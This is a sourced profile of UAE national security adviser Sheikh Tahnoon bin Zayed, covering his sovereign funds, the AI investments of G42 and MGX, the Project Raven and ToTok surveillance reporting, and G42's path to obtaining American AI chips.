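# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan: security career, business empire and stated views on AI

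## His offices and companies, and what each one controls

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, born in 1968, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He also chairs companies and state funds that invest Abu Dhabi's wealth. The two most important for artificial intelligence are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company founded in 2018, and MGX, a technology investor launched in 2024. MGX holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude. G42 needs advanced American chips, which the US government licenses for export, so his business affairs have become a foreign policy question in Washington.

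The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi has most of the land and nearly all the oil, and by custom its ruler is also the federal president. The ruler appoints the people who run the emirate, many of them his brothers and sons, and voters have almost no say in it. State money is controlled in much the same way. A single body, the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, oversees the main state funds and the oil company ADNOC, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. As national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon reports directly to the chairman of the Supreme Council for National Security, according to The National's *Profile* of March 2023. He is also the ruler's brother and, according to a board announcement by ADQ (2025), a member of the financial council, so his title is a little misleading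 if read in the American sense of a staff job.

### Career

He held an early post in the private department of his father, Sheikh Zayed, the UAE's founding president, and chaired the Presidential Aviation Authority from 2009 to 2013. Al Amir, in *Sheikh Tahnoun*, dates his time as deputy national security adviser to 2013. President Khalifa, another of Zayed's sons, promoted him to national security adviser in February 2016. On 29 March 2023 Sheikh Mohamed, who had succeeded Khalifa the year before, made him a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi alongside their brother Hazza. The same day Sheikh Mohamed named his own son, Sheikh Khaled, crown prince, an appointment that affected the control of state money three years later.

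Sheikh Tahnoon still held both public offices in autumn 2026, when The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) listed both titles. He took on most of the business posts with a known starting date after 2016, when he was already running national security.

### The bodies he chairs

Old profiles are unreliable on what Sheikh Tahnoon chairs today. Aletihad's *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد* (2026) reports that he led a board meeting of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund, on 26 November 2026. In October, he chaired MGX's third board meeting of the year, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). Al Bayan's *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026) reports that he also chaired a session of the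 Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (the AI Council) that month.

The evidence for his other posts is older. He chaired G42's year-end meeting for 2025, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. In January 2026, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* still named him as chairman of International Holding Company (IHC), a publicly traded conglomerate. The most recent source for his posts at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Royal Group, a private conglomerate, is Gulf Business' *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2025).

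| Body | What it does | Who owns it | In the chair since | Size | Latest evidence that he chairs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADIA | Invests state money in shares, bonds, property, infrastructure and private equity | Government of Abu Dhabi | March 2023 | About $1.18 trillion | November 2026 |
| MGX | Invests in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and AI software | Founding partners: the state fund Mubadala, and G42 | 2024 | $49 billion raised for an AI fund | October 2026 |
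| G42 | AI, cloud computing and data centres | Private; Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft have all bought in | By 2021 | No public valuation | Year-end 2025 |
| IHC | Holds companies across many industries | Listed; Royal Group has been the largest shareholder | 2020 | Among the largest companies on Abu Dhabi's exchange | January 2026 |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | Banking | Listed | 2017 | The UAE's largest lender | 2025 |
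| Royal Group | Property, construction, food, hospitality, aviation, health care | Private | Before 2023 | More than 60 companies, 20,000 staff (2023) | 2025 |
| AI Council | Sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy and priorities | A government body | January 2024 | 11 members | October 2026 |

First Abu Dhabi Bank was formed by a merger between National Bank of Abu Dhabi and First Gulf Bank. Sheikh Tahnoon probably did not found First Gulf Bank in 1992, as is sometimes claimed. The bank gave its founding year as 1979, when he was ten, and The National did not credit him as a founder when it covered the merger. He may have become an investor later.

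### What "his" company means

Journalists often call MGX his company, though that may overstate his ownership. When MGX launched, Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX* named Mubadala and G42 as the founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok* calls MGX Abu Dhabi-owned. Neither article gives the two founders' stakes. Mubadala's stake is state money, so any personal interest of his in the founders' share would have to run through G42.

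G42's ownership is only partly public. In 2020 Mubadala took a minority stake in exchange for two of its own technology companies, Injazat and Khazna Data Centers (Khan, *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*). The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested later and sent its co-chief executive, Egon Durban, to the board. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, is now also a director. (The $15.2 billion Microsoft investment that G42's board highlighted at the end of 2025 is a far broader commitment to the UAE, not the size of Microsoft's stake in G42.) None of these announcements identifies a controlling owner. The ownership may change again, as the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين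 أمريكيين* (2026).

G42 and MGX also share most of their directors. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, sits on both boards. So do Martin Edelman, G42's chief executive Peng Xiao, and Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs Abu Dhabi's finance department. In March 2025 MGX bought a minority stake in Khazna, whose majority shareholder was G42 (Khazna, 2025). Sheikh Tahnoon therefore chaired both the buyer and Khazna's parent company. A price agreed between related companies is weaker evidence of market value than one agreed between unrelated companies, though such deals are common everywhere and these ties are public.

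The complaint that his companies crowd out private firms is strongest against Royal Group, the most clearly private business on the list. Its 60-odd companies work in construction, food and hospitality, where an ordinary Emirati family firm might hope to compete. Rivals bidding against Royal Group know that its chairman also chairs the country's largest bank and sits on the council that oversees the state funds. It is much harder to establish whether they lose contracts or credit because of this. That would take data on tenders and lending, and Royal Group, as a private company, doesn't have to publish its own. The complaint is weaker against G42 and MGX, because few private Emirati firms could raise the sums needed for data centres and stakes in AI developers, and both companies work alongside outside investors such as Silver Lake.

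### The AI Council

The AI Council, which Sheikh Mohamed created in January 2024, is the only body on the list that makes policy. Al Bayan describes it as the highest authority in Abu Dhabi for projects, investment and research in AI and advanced technology. It writes the emirate's strategies in these fields and sets funding priorities. Its agenda on 6 October 2026 covered a joint UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, research and recruitment, open-source models, and a plan to make the emirate's government the first in the world to run fully on AI by 2027.

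Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince, is vice-chairman. A resolution of October 2025, which Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* sets out, gives the other nine members:

- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the secretary general, who is also vice-chairman of MGX according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*
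- Ahmed Al Mazrouei, who chairs the President's Office for Strategic Affairs
- Sultan Al Jaber, the head of ADNOC
- Jassem Al Zaabi, of the finance department
- Mohamed Alsuwaidi, the UAE's investment minister
- Faisal Al Bannai, who founded the cybersecurity company DarkMatter
- Peng Xiao, of G42
- Humaid Abushibs and Ahmed Al Kuttab, the two additions to the list that Sheikh Mohamed had approved earlier in 2025

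The chairman and the chief executive of G42 both sit on the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, as do three MGX directors besides Sheikh Tahnoon. In most countries this would count as a conflict of interest, but Abu Dhabi's leaders seem to have intended it. Abu Dhabi Media Office says the council leads investment and research programmes as well as regulation, which would be a reason to include the main investors. The drawback is that no member, except perhaps the crown prince, is clearly in a position to refuse G42.

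### The fund he lost in 2026

Until January 2026, Sheikh Tahnoon's portfolio also included ADQ, a state holding company founded in 2018. It owned much of what keeps Abu Dhabi running, including Etihad Airways, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company and the local stock exchange. The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad* (2026) put ADQ's assets at more than $263 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon was still chairing its board on 19 December 2025.

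On 12 January the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs appointed a board for L'IMAD, a new state investment company, with Sheikh Khaled as chairman. Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi names board of new sovereign investment firm* does not name Sheikh Tahnoon among the members. On 29 January ADQ's chief executive, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, left to run Lunate, an Abu Dhabi asset manager. A day later the council folded all of ADQ into L'IMAD. The announcement mentioned growth and continuity in investment policy but, as Semafor pointed out, not Sheikh Tahnoon. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) treated the change as a large gain for Sheikh Khaled. Global Finance's *Sheikh Khaled bin Mohammed bin Zayed* estimates that his fund now has around $300 billion.

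Sheikh Tahnoon seems to have received nothing formal in return. He chairs the Investment Affairs Council, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan* lists a meeting of it in 2026, but he was already chairing it in 2025. A stronger candidate is Lunate, which manages about $115 billion. Semafor reports that its anchor investors were ADQ and Chimera Investment, both connected to Sheikh Tahnoon. Alsuwaidi's move to Lunate put an executive who had worked under Sheikh Tahnoon in charge of another large pool of capital. But ADQ's share of Lunate presumably went to L'IMAD with everything else, so it would be a stretch to call this compensation.

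The episode may have been a demotion, but the loss was smaller than the headlines suggested, since ADIA alone is more than four times the size of ADQ. The bigger change was in the kind of assets he controls. He gave up an airline, a nuclear power company and a stock exchange, which gave him influence over the domestic economy, and kept the main overseas fund and the AI companies. He also gave up some AI business. Under his chairmanship, ADQ had agreed a $25 billion venture with Energy Capital Partners to power data centres in the United States.

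### How much money he controls

Press estimates of the assets under Sheikh Tahnoon run from $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Gulf Business credited him in 2025 with "direct control over more than $1.4tn in assets", naming ADIA, MGX, G42, ADQ and First Abu Dhabi Bank, but without showing a sum. It is possible to reconstruct most of one. ADIA at a round $1 trillion, ADQ at $263 billion and MGX at $50 billion come to $1.31 trillion, which leaves less than $100 billion or so for everything else. (The same profile mentions a UAE plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The match with his total is a coincidence.)

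All of these totals predate the loss of ADQ. On newer figures, ADIA has $1.18 trillion and MGX has raised $49 billion. Together that is about $1.23 trillion, of which ADIA accounts for 96 per cent. The ADIA figure is an outside estimate, because ADIA doesn't publish its total.

Adding the smaller bodies to the total risks counting some assets twice. G42 is a founding partner of MGX, so whatever it holds there would be counted under both names, and both own part of Khazna's data centres. Royal Group's value already includes its IHC shares. A bank's assets differ from these holdings because they are mostly loans funded with depositors' money, and its chairman can't spend them.

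Sheikh Tahnoon's control over state funds differs from ownership. ADIA belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. He chairs it because the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs appointed him in a restructuring that Al Amir reported in March 2023, and the UAE's vice-president and the crown prince both attended ADIA's November 2026 board meeting. ADQ is the best evidence of the difference, because the council took $263 billion out of his portfolio with one resolution, which could not happen to an owner. But he is a member of that council, and in a ruling family the line between state and private wealth is less clear than an organisation chart suggests. It seems about right to say that he oversees the trillion dollars, but not to call it his fortune, as some headlines have.

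### What MGX has bought

MGX is a small part of the total by value but probably the most important part for AI. In 2026 it changed from a founder-backed investor to one that raises money on a large scale. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reported the $49 billion raise and a target of more than $100 billion in assets.

MGX's longest-running investment is in OpenAI. By May 2026 it had co-led a $122 billion funding round for the company, its fifth follow-on investment there, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). At that meeting, the board also reviewed MGX's part in a $2.1 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. By October MGX had joined a $65 billion round for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, at a valuation of $965 billion, and a $5 billion round for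 the data company Databricks at $190 billion. These amounts are the totals from all investors in each round, and neither account gives MGX's share.

At the October meeting, the directors also discussed MGX's investment in SpaceX, which had raised about $85.7 billion in its stock market flotation. Al Bayan reports that they pointed to SpaceX's fast-growing revenue from renting out computing power, a business that fits MGX's AI portfolio. MGX had earlier backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Arabian Business. The directors also heard that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for possible flotations, and considered using some existing holdings to return cash to early investors. MGX has also made one large cryptocurrency investment, a $2 billion stake in the exchange Binance.

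MGX is also an equity partner in Stargate, the project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Data Center Observer's *MGX*, an unsigned database, puts its share at $7 billion of the first $100 billion, but this is a weak source for such a large figure. In September 2025 MGX and Silver Lake bought 51 per cent of Altera, Intel's programmable chip business, for about $3.3 billion. MGX did not immediately disclose its portion. MGX expected the contracted data centre capacity of all its portfolio companies to pass 8 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026. By comparison, the same database lists the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 gigawatts.

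The TikTok stake is politically the most delicate. A US law of April 2024 required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025) reported that ByteDance signed a deal with a group of investors in December 2025. Under the deal, MGX, Oracle and Silver Lake would take 15 per cent each and ByteDance would keep 19.9 per cent. The new company began on 22 January 2026, according to the press release in UAE Preferred's *MGX joins Oracle and Silver Lake as managing investors in US TikTok*. MGX has not published a value for its stake, but LexisNexis' *Oracle’s stake in TikTok US joint venture is worth roughly $2 billion* describes a filing in which Oracle valued its identical stake at roughly $2 billion.

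Americans hold a majority of the seven seats on the TikTok joint venture's board. David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, holds one of the others, and his duties at MGX include overseeing data privacy and cybersecurity, according to EnterpriseAM's *MGX's exec on board of new TikTok JV*. Congress had forced the sale largely because it worried that a foreign government could access Americans' data. Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, which is one of the new company's three managing investors.

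## The surveillance reporting: DarkMatter, ToTok and G42

In January 2019, while Sheikh Tahnoon was national security adviser, Reuters reported on Project Raven, a hacking unit in the UAE whose staff included former American intelligence officers. That December, the New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular chat app, was an Emirati government spying tool. Both were linked to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company, and ToTok was also linked to G42. There is strong evidence that Project Raven worked for the Emirati state, but weaker evidence that ToTok was a spying tool. The case for Sheikh Tahnoon's personal involvement in either rests mostly on the offices he held.

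### Project Raven

The Americans on Project Raven helped the UAE government break into phones and computers. The programme behind it, DREAD, was older. Reuters examined more than 10,000 DREAD documents, the earliest from 2008, for a follow-up investigation that the Taipei Times (2019) carried. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, had won security consulting contracts in the UAE after the September 2001 attacks, including one to help build a secret spying unit. Clarke told Reuters that the purpose was to fight al-Qaeda.

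By the time Reuters learned of the unit, it was pursuing a much wider set of people, including opposition leaders, dissidents and journalists, according to The Record's summary of Reuters' findings in *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE*. Reuters named the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman and the emir of Qatar among the targets.

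Reuters based its first report on interviews with nine former Raven operatives and thousands of pages of project documents and emails, according to a summary by the Greek outlet Proto Thema. One of them, Lori Stroud, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) analyst, spoke under her own name. None of the people Reuters interviewed was an Emirati citizen. Foreign contractors are good witnesses to their daily work, but they probably know less about which officials in Abu Dhabi wanted it done.

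An American contractor employed the team at first. Around the start of 2016 the government moved the work to an Emirati company, which Reuters identified as DarkMatter, and several of the Americans moved with it.

Anwar Gargash, then the UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, said that the country had a "cyber capability" and had to protect itself, but that it did not target American citizens or friendly countries. His denial did not cover Emirati dissidents or Qatar, with which the UAE had cut relations in 2017.

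DarkMatter's chief executive, Karim Sabbagh, wrote to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in February 2019 that the company had never run offensive cyber operations against people of any nationality. Its founder, Faisal Al Bannai, had told the Associated Press a year earlier that DarkMatter did not take part in hacking, but he acknowledged that it had close business ties to the government and had hired former CIA and NSA analysts.

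### The 2021 prosecution

The best evidence about the unit comes from an American court case. In September 2021, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend criminal charges and later drop them if the defendants keep to its terms. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* identifies all three as members of Project Raven. (The Record calls them former NSA employees, which is wrong for at least one of them. Gericke had served in the US military but never worked in the intelligence community, according to the agreement.)

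The three were charged with conspiring to break US arms export law and conspiring to commit computer and access-device fraud. Americans need a US licence to provide defence services to a foreign government, and the three had none for their work at the Emirati company, so the first charge applied regardless of whom the unit had spied on. Their previous employer, the American contractor, had a licence and had warned them before they left that they would need new authorisation.

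Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, sums that match the minimum after-tax earnings prosecutors attributed to each man. The three also gave up any future US security clearance and promised never to work for the UAE's intelligence, police or armed forces again. The agreement ran for three years, after which the Justice Department was to seek dismissal of the charges against anyone who had complied. The case never went to trial, but the defendants admitted the facts under oath and may not contradict them in public.

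The admissions in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* go well beyond the licence. From January 2016 the Americans did the same work as before, in the same building and with the same equipment, but with better pay and a bigger budget. Their unit mainly broke into computers and devices for UAE government agencies, and it gained access to data from thousands of targets around the world. The company paid one American firm about $750,000 and another more than $1.3 million for hacking tools. Baier took orders from a UAE agency and reported back to it, and the agency also approved targets. He sometimes advised senior government officials, whom prosecutors did not name.

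Prosecutors did not name the company either, calling it only "U.A.E. CO". Reuters identified it as DarkMatter, and it fits, since Reuters and the prosecutors both describe the American team moving to an Emirati company at about the same time. If Reuters is right, Sabbagh's denial is very hard to reconcile with what three of the company's former managers later swore to. Gargash's denial is harder to test, because the three also admitted reaching servers in the United States, but that isn't the same as targeting Americans.

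### ToTok

ToTok offered free messages and video calls in a country that restricted WhatsApp and Skype. According to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019), it was at the top of the UAE app charts and had users in Europe, the United States and the wider Middle East. In *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool* (2019), Mazzetti, Perlroth and Bergman reported for the New York Times that the UAE government used the app to try to track the conversations, movements and relationships of everyone who installed it. They cited their own investigation of the app and its developers, and American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment.

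Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores, but the removals only weakly support the surveillance allegation. Apple told Fortune (2019) that it was still investigating, and Google cited only a "policy issue".

Examining the app could not settle the question either. Patrick Wardle, the security researcher who analysed it for the Times, argued that a government had no need to hack people who would willingly hand over their contacts, video chats and location. Ordinary chat apps collect much of the same information. ToTok would be a spying tool if the UAE government had access to that information, and the public evidence for such access comes mainly from the unnamed officials. They may well have been right. A classified assessment is a more serious basis than rumour, but nobody outside the US government can check its evidence or level of confidence.

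Giacomo Ziani, who presented himself as ToTok's co-creator, defended the app in an interview with the Associated Press in January 2020. He denied knowing that people and companies linked to the project had ties to Emirati intelligence. The UAE's telecoms regulator responded that the country's rules prohibit unlawful interception. This does not fully address the Times's report, since interception authorised by the government may be lawful in the UAE.

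### How the companies connect

A company called Breej Holding published ToTok. According to Al Bawaba's *Probe Reveals UAE is Using Messaging App ToTok as Spying Tool*, the Times drew on a technical analysis and interviews with computer security experts to conclude that Breej was "most likely" a front company affiliated with DarkMatter. The analysis and the American intelligence assessment also linked the app to Pax AI, an Abu Dhabi data-mining firm that appeared to have ties to DarkMatter. Pax AI had its headquarters in the same building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency, and DarkMatter had been based there until shortly before.

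Sharing an address with an intelligence agency is suggestive, but it doesn't establish who owned Breej or who gave its staff instructions. The Times qualified its claims with "most likely" and "appears". Shareholder records would be better evidence of ownership. The Times also reported that the FBI was investigating DarkMatter for possible cybercrimes. The charges in the 2021 agreement were against three individuals, not the company.

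G42's main connection to DarkMatter and ToTok is Peng Xiao, now its chief executive. Xiao studied in the United States and was chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a listed software company in Virginia. In 2015 he became chief executive of Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. Pegasus is unrelated to the spyware of the same name sold by the Israeli company NSO Group. The Wire China also reports that both Xiao and G42 were involved in creating ToTok.

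The dates make it doubtful that Xiao ran DarkMatter's hacking, as is sometimes inferred from his time at Pegasus. He took the job in 2015, and according to the admissions in the American case, the Emirati company did not have the expertise for offensive hacking until it hired the Raven managers around the start of 2016. Those managers worked in a separate unit, with Baier as its senior American executive. Xiao, who was not a defendant, may have known about the unit as head of a subsidiary, or his company may have handled its data, but his job title alone is not evidence of either. The ToTok allegation matters more for G42 because it concerns what Xiao and the company are themselves said to have done.

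### What ties Sheikh Tahnoon to them

| Link | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He was deputy national security adviser from 2013 and adviser from February 2016 | Public appointments | Seniority in the field, with any orders left to inference |
| UAE agencies directed the hacking unit | Court document with sworn admissions (US Department of Justice) | State control, through agencies that prosecutors did not name |
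| The UAE government used ToTok to spy | Unnamed American officials (Mazzetti and colleagues) | State use of the app |
| G42, which he chairs, helped to create ToTok | Press report (The Wire China) | A company link, though he may not have been chairman at the time |
| Al Bannai and Xiao sit on the AI Council, which he chairs | Official resolution of October 2025 | A working relationship years later |

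Sheikh Tahnoon probably did not start the hacking programme. Its documents go back to 2008, five years before his first known security post. If he had a part in the decision to move it to the Emirati company, it was more likely as deputy adviser than as national security adviser. He was promoted in February 2016, the month the move ended, but Baier, Adams and Gericke had agreed to change employers in about October 2015, and the government began moving the contracts that December.

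There is more reason to suspect Tahnoon's involvement after February 2016. He was then the UAE's national security adviser, and the unit spied on thousands of targets for the state for more than three years. He probably knew about the spying and may have approved it. But another official may have commanded the programme, and the court papers do not identify who supervised the two UAE agencies involved. The agreement's closest reference to the ruling family is a clause that bars UAE officials, rulers and their families from reimbursing the defendants for their penalties without prosecutors' consent. Prosecutors accused no member of the family of wrongdoing.

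Sheikh Tahnoon is also linked to ToTok through G42. He was chairman of the company by 2021, but it isn't clear whether he already held the post in 2019. Even if he did, a chairman doesn't necessarily approve each product. Both operations appear to have fallen within areas where he had authority, but the public evidence does not show that he ordered either one.

The AI Council seats are the strongest link in the table, but they date from long after the events, so they can't show what Sheikh Tahnoon knew in 2016 or 2019. They do suggest that the surveillance reporting did neither man much harm in Abu Dhabi, which is relevant to how far foreign governments should rely on G42's assurances about data. Sheikh Mohamed, who issued the resolution, was formally responsible for the appointments.

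Direct evidence would have to come from an Emirati document or from someone who worked closely with him, and both are scarce. He has given no extensive media interviews, and many people who work with him have signed confidentiality agreements, according to Shqipmedia's *Princi, spiunazhi dhe AI-ja* (2026), an Albanian account of the profile that the Guardian published around 1 October 2026. A former American national security official quoted there called him quiet but always present. That description of his influence doesn't show whether he ordered these operations or was merely told about them.

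Wired's profile, reproduced in Wildcats and Black Sheep's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, lists state-sponsored hacking and surveillance technology among G42's particular strengths. It cites no document or witness for this claim, which should therefore carry less weight than the 2021 admissions, though those concern a different company.

A CIA officer working under diplomatic cover in Abu Dhabi also examined Xiao's past and G42's former ties to Chinese technology and surveillance businesses, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarised. In that inquiry, American officials worried mainly that advanced US technology might reach Beijing through G42.

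## How G42 moved from Chinese suppliers to American chips

In 2023 G42 used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that the US government has blacklisted, and American officials doubted they could trust G42 with advanced chips. By July 2026 G42 could buy those chips without a licence. In between, it removed the Huawei equipment, took on Microsoft as a shareholder and agreed to American monitoring. A company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon also bought nearly half of a cryptocurrency business from the families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy. Democrats in Congress suspect that this purchase secured G42's access to the chips. The public evidence points to a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the US agreed to allow the chip sales in exchange for the purchase.

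### The concern over China

A Chinese company can use American chips that never enter China by renting a data centre's computers over the internet. US officials therefore cared about who could use G42's computers as well as where they were located.

US intelligence believed that Beijing was trying to use its relationship with G42 to gain access to American technology and AI research, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoting the Journal in a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026), wrote that the information came from intercepted communications. The intercepts concerned China's aims and don't show that G42 cooperated.

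In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, the officer who examined Peng Xiao's past, to find out whether the United States could trust Sheikh Tahnoon with the technology. Gannon became close to Sheikh Tahnoon and Peng Xiao. When American intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, he reportedly hinted at them to Emirati officials so the officials could deal with them. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks.

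Gannon's help probably sped up the break with Huawei, but it made him a less independent judge of the result. A company that learns what investigators have noticed can fix the problem or hide it better. Officials in Washington disagreed about the approach, and some feared the United States was giving away a major advantage to a country it did not fully trust. Gannon has since left the CIA and, according to the Journal, now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials.

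G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved computing work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal, which also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The Biden administration supported the partnership even as it tightened controls on chip exports generally, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

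Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi asset manager, was taking over a G42 fund that invested in China. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes the transfer as a possible attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. Lunate's anchor investors were connected to Sheikh Tahnoon, so the holdings may have stayed within his circle after leaving G42. This is a fairly small problem for chip security, because owning shares in a Chinese company doesn't give that company access to G42's servers. But it weakens any claim that Sheikh Tahnoon himself had cut his business ties with China.

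A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence under Biden had linked technology from G42 to improvements in Chinese missiles. The Democrats' report describes it as American technology, while the headline of the article it cites calls it "UAE technology". The difference matters because export controls exist to stop American technology from being passed on in this way, though G42 sharing its own technology would also be worrying, since it would show that the company was close to China's military suppliers.

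The Democrats' report includes no response from G42. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had, to the best of his knowledge, cut its Chinese ties, and that the government had done thorough due diligence. Even if G42 had cut those ties by 2026, the allegation about earlier years could still be true.

### From a framework to licence-free chips

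In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. The UAE was in the middle tier, whose members could buy advanced chips up to a cap. Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House in March, the month the UAE made its $1.4 trillion investment pledge. He also asked American officials to approve chip imports, according to Journal reporting that Warren cites.

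The Commerce Department withdrew the Biden rule on 13 May, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf. A preliminary agreement the next day would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. On 15 May the two presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first phase would be a one-gigawatt data centre, and G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

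Withdrawing the Biden rule removed the cap, but older rules still required a licence for every sale. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes months of delay, during which the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The first licences covered American companies working in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, and left out G42, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

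On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of one year's allotment under the May framework. Just Security estimated that it was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2 per cent of the planned campus.

G42 meanwhile offered the Americans more oversight. It planned to run the licensed chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls it had developed and the US government had approved, according to Fast Company Middle East. On 23 February 2026 it announced an Assurance Compute Framework for protecting American chips across Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the AI supply chain. Helberg told Congress that month that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let US officials check G42's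 clusters for breaches of export rules.

The Democrats object that G42 should not define the standards for its own chip purchases. That is a fair concern, though controls designed by a company can work if someone else audits them. The monitoring system is therefore the most important of these promises. It seems to have been unfinished in April, when the State Department acknowledged that the Regulated Technology Environment was operational but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

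By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, the Journal reported. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into an export category that includes close American allies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. It also commits the department to reviewing applications involving MGX "favorably". The stated reasons include the UAE's investments in the United States and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

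The change also removed some safeguards. Just Security points out that limits on Chinese customers' remote use of UAE data centres were conditions of the export licences, so they don't apply when no licence is needed. General bans on certain users and uses still apply, but the US government now depends more on G42's own controls to learn of a breach.

G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027. If the company has not become American by then, it must apply to keep its status. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. Such a sale would give Washington more legal power over the company and would presumably reduce Sheikh Tahnoon's control. Congress could also tighten access to chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported that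 in November lawmakers were pushing to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill.

### What was running by late 2026

Few details about the deliveries are public. Just Security reported that only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before the July rule, but could not say how many. Peng Xiao had said in January that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts online at Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing on the campus with Nvidia and other American companies. Just Security estimates that the 35,000 licensed chips would use 100 megawatts, so G42 probably needs more hardware to fill the first stage.

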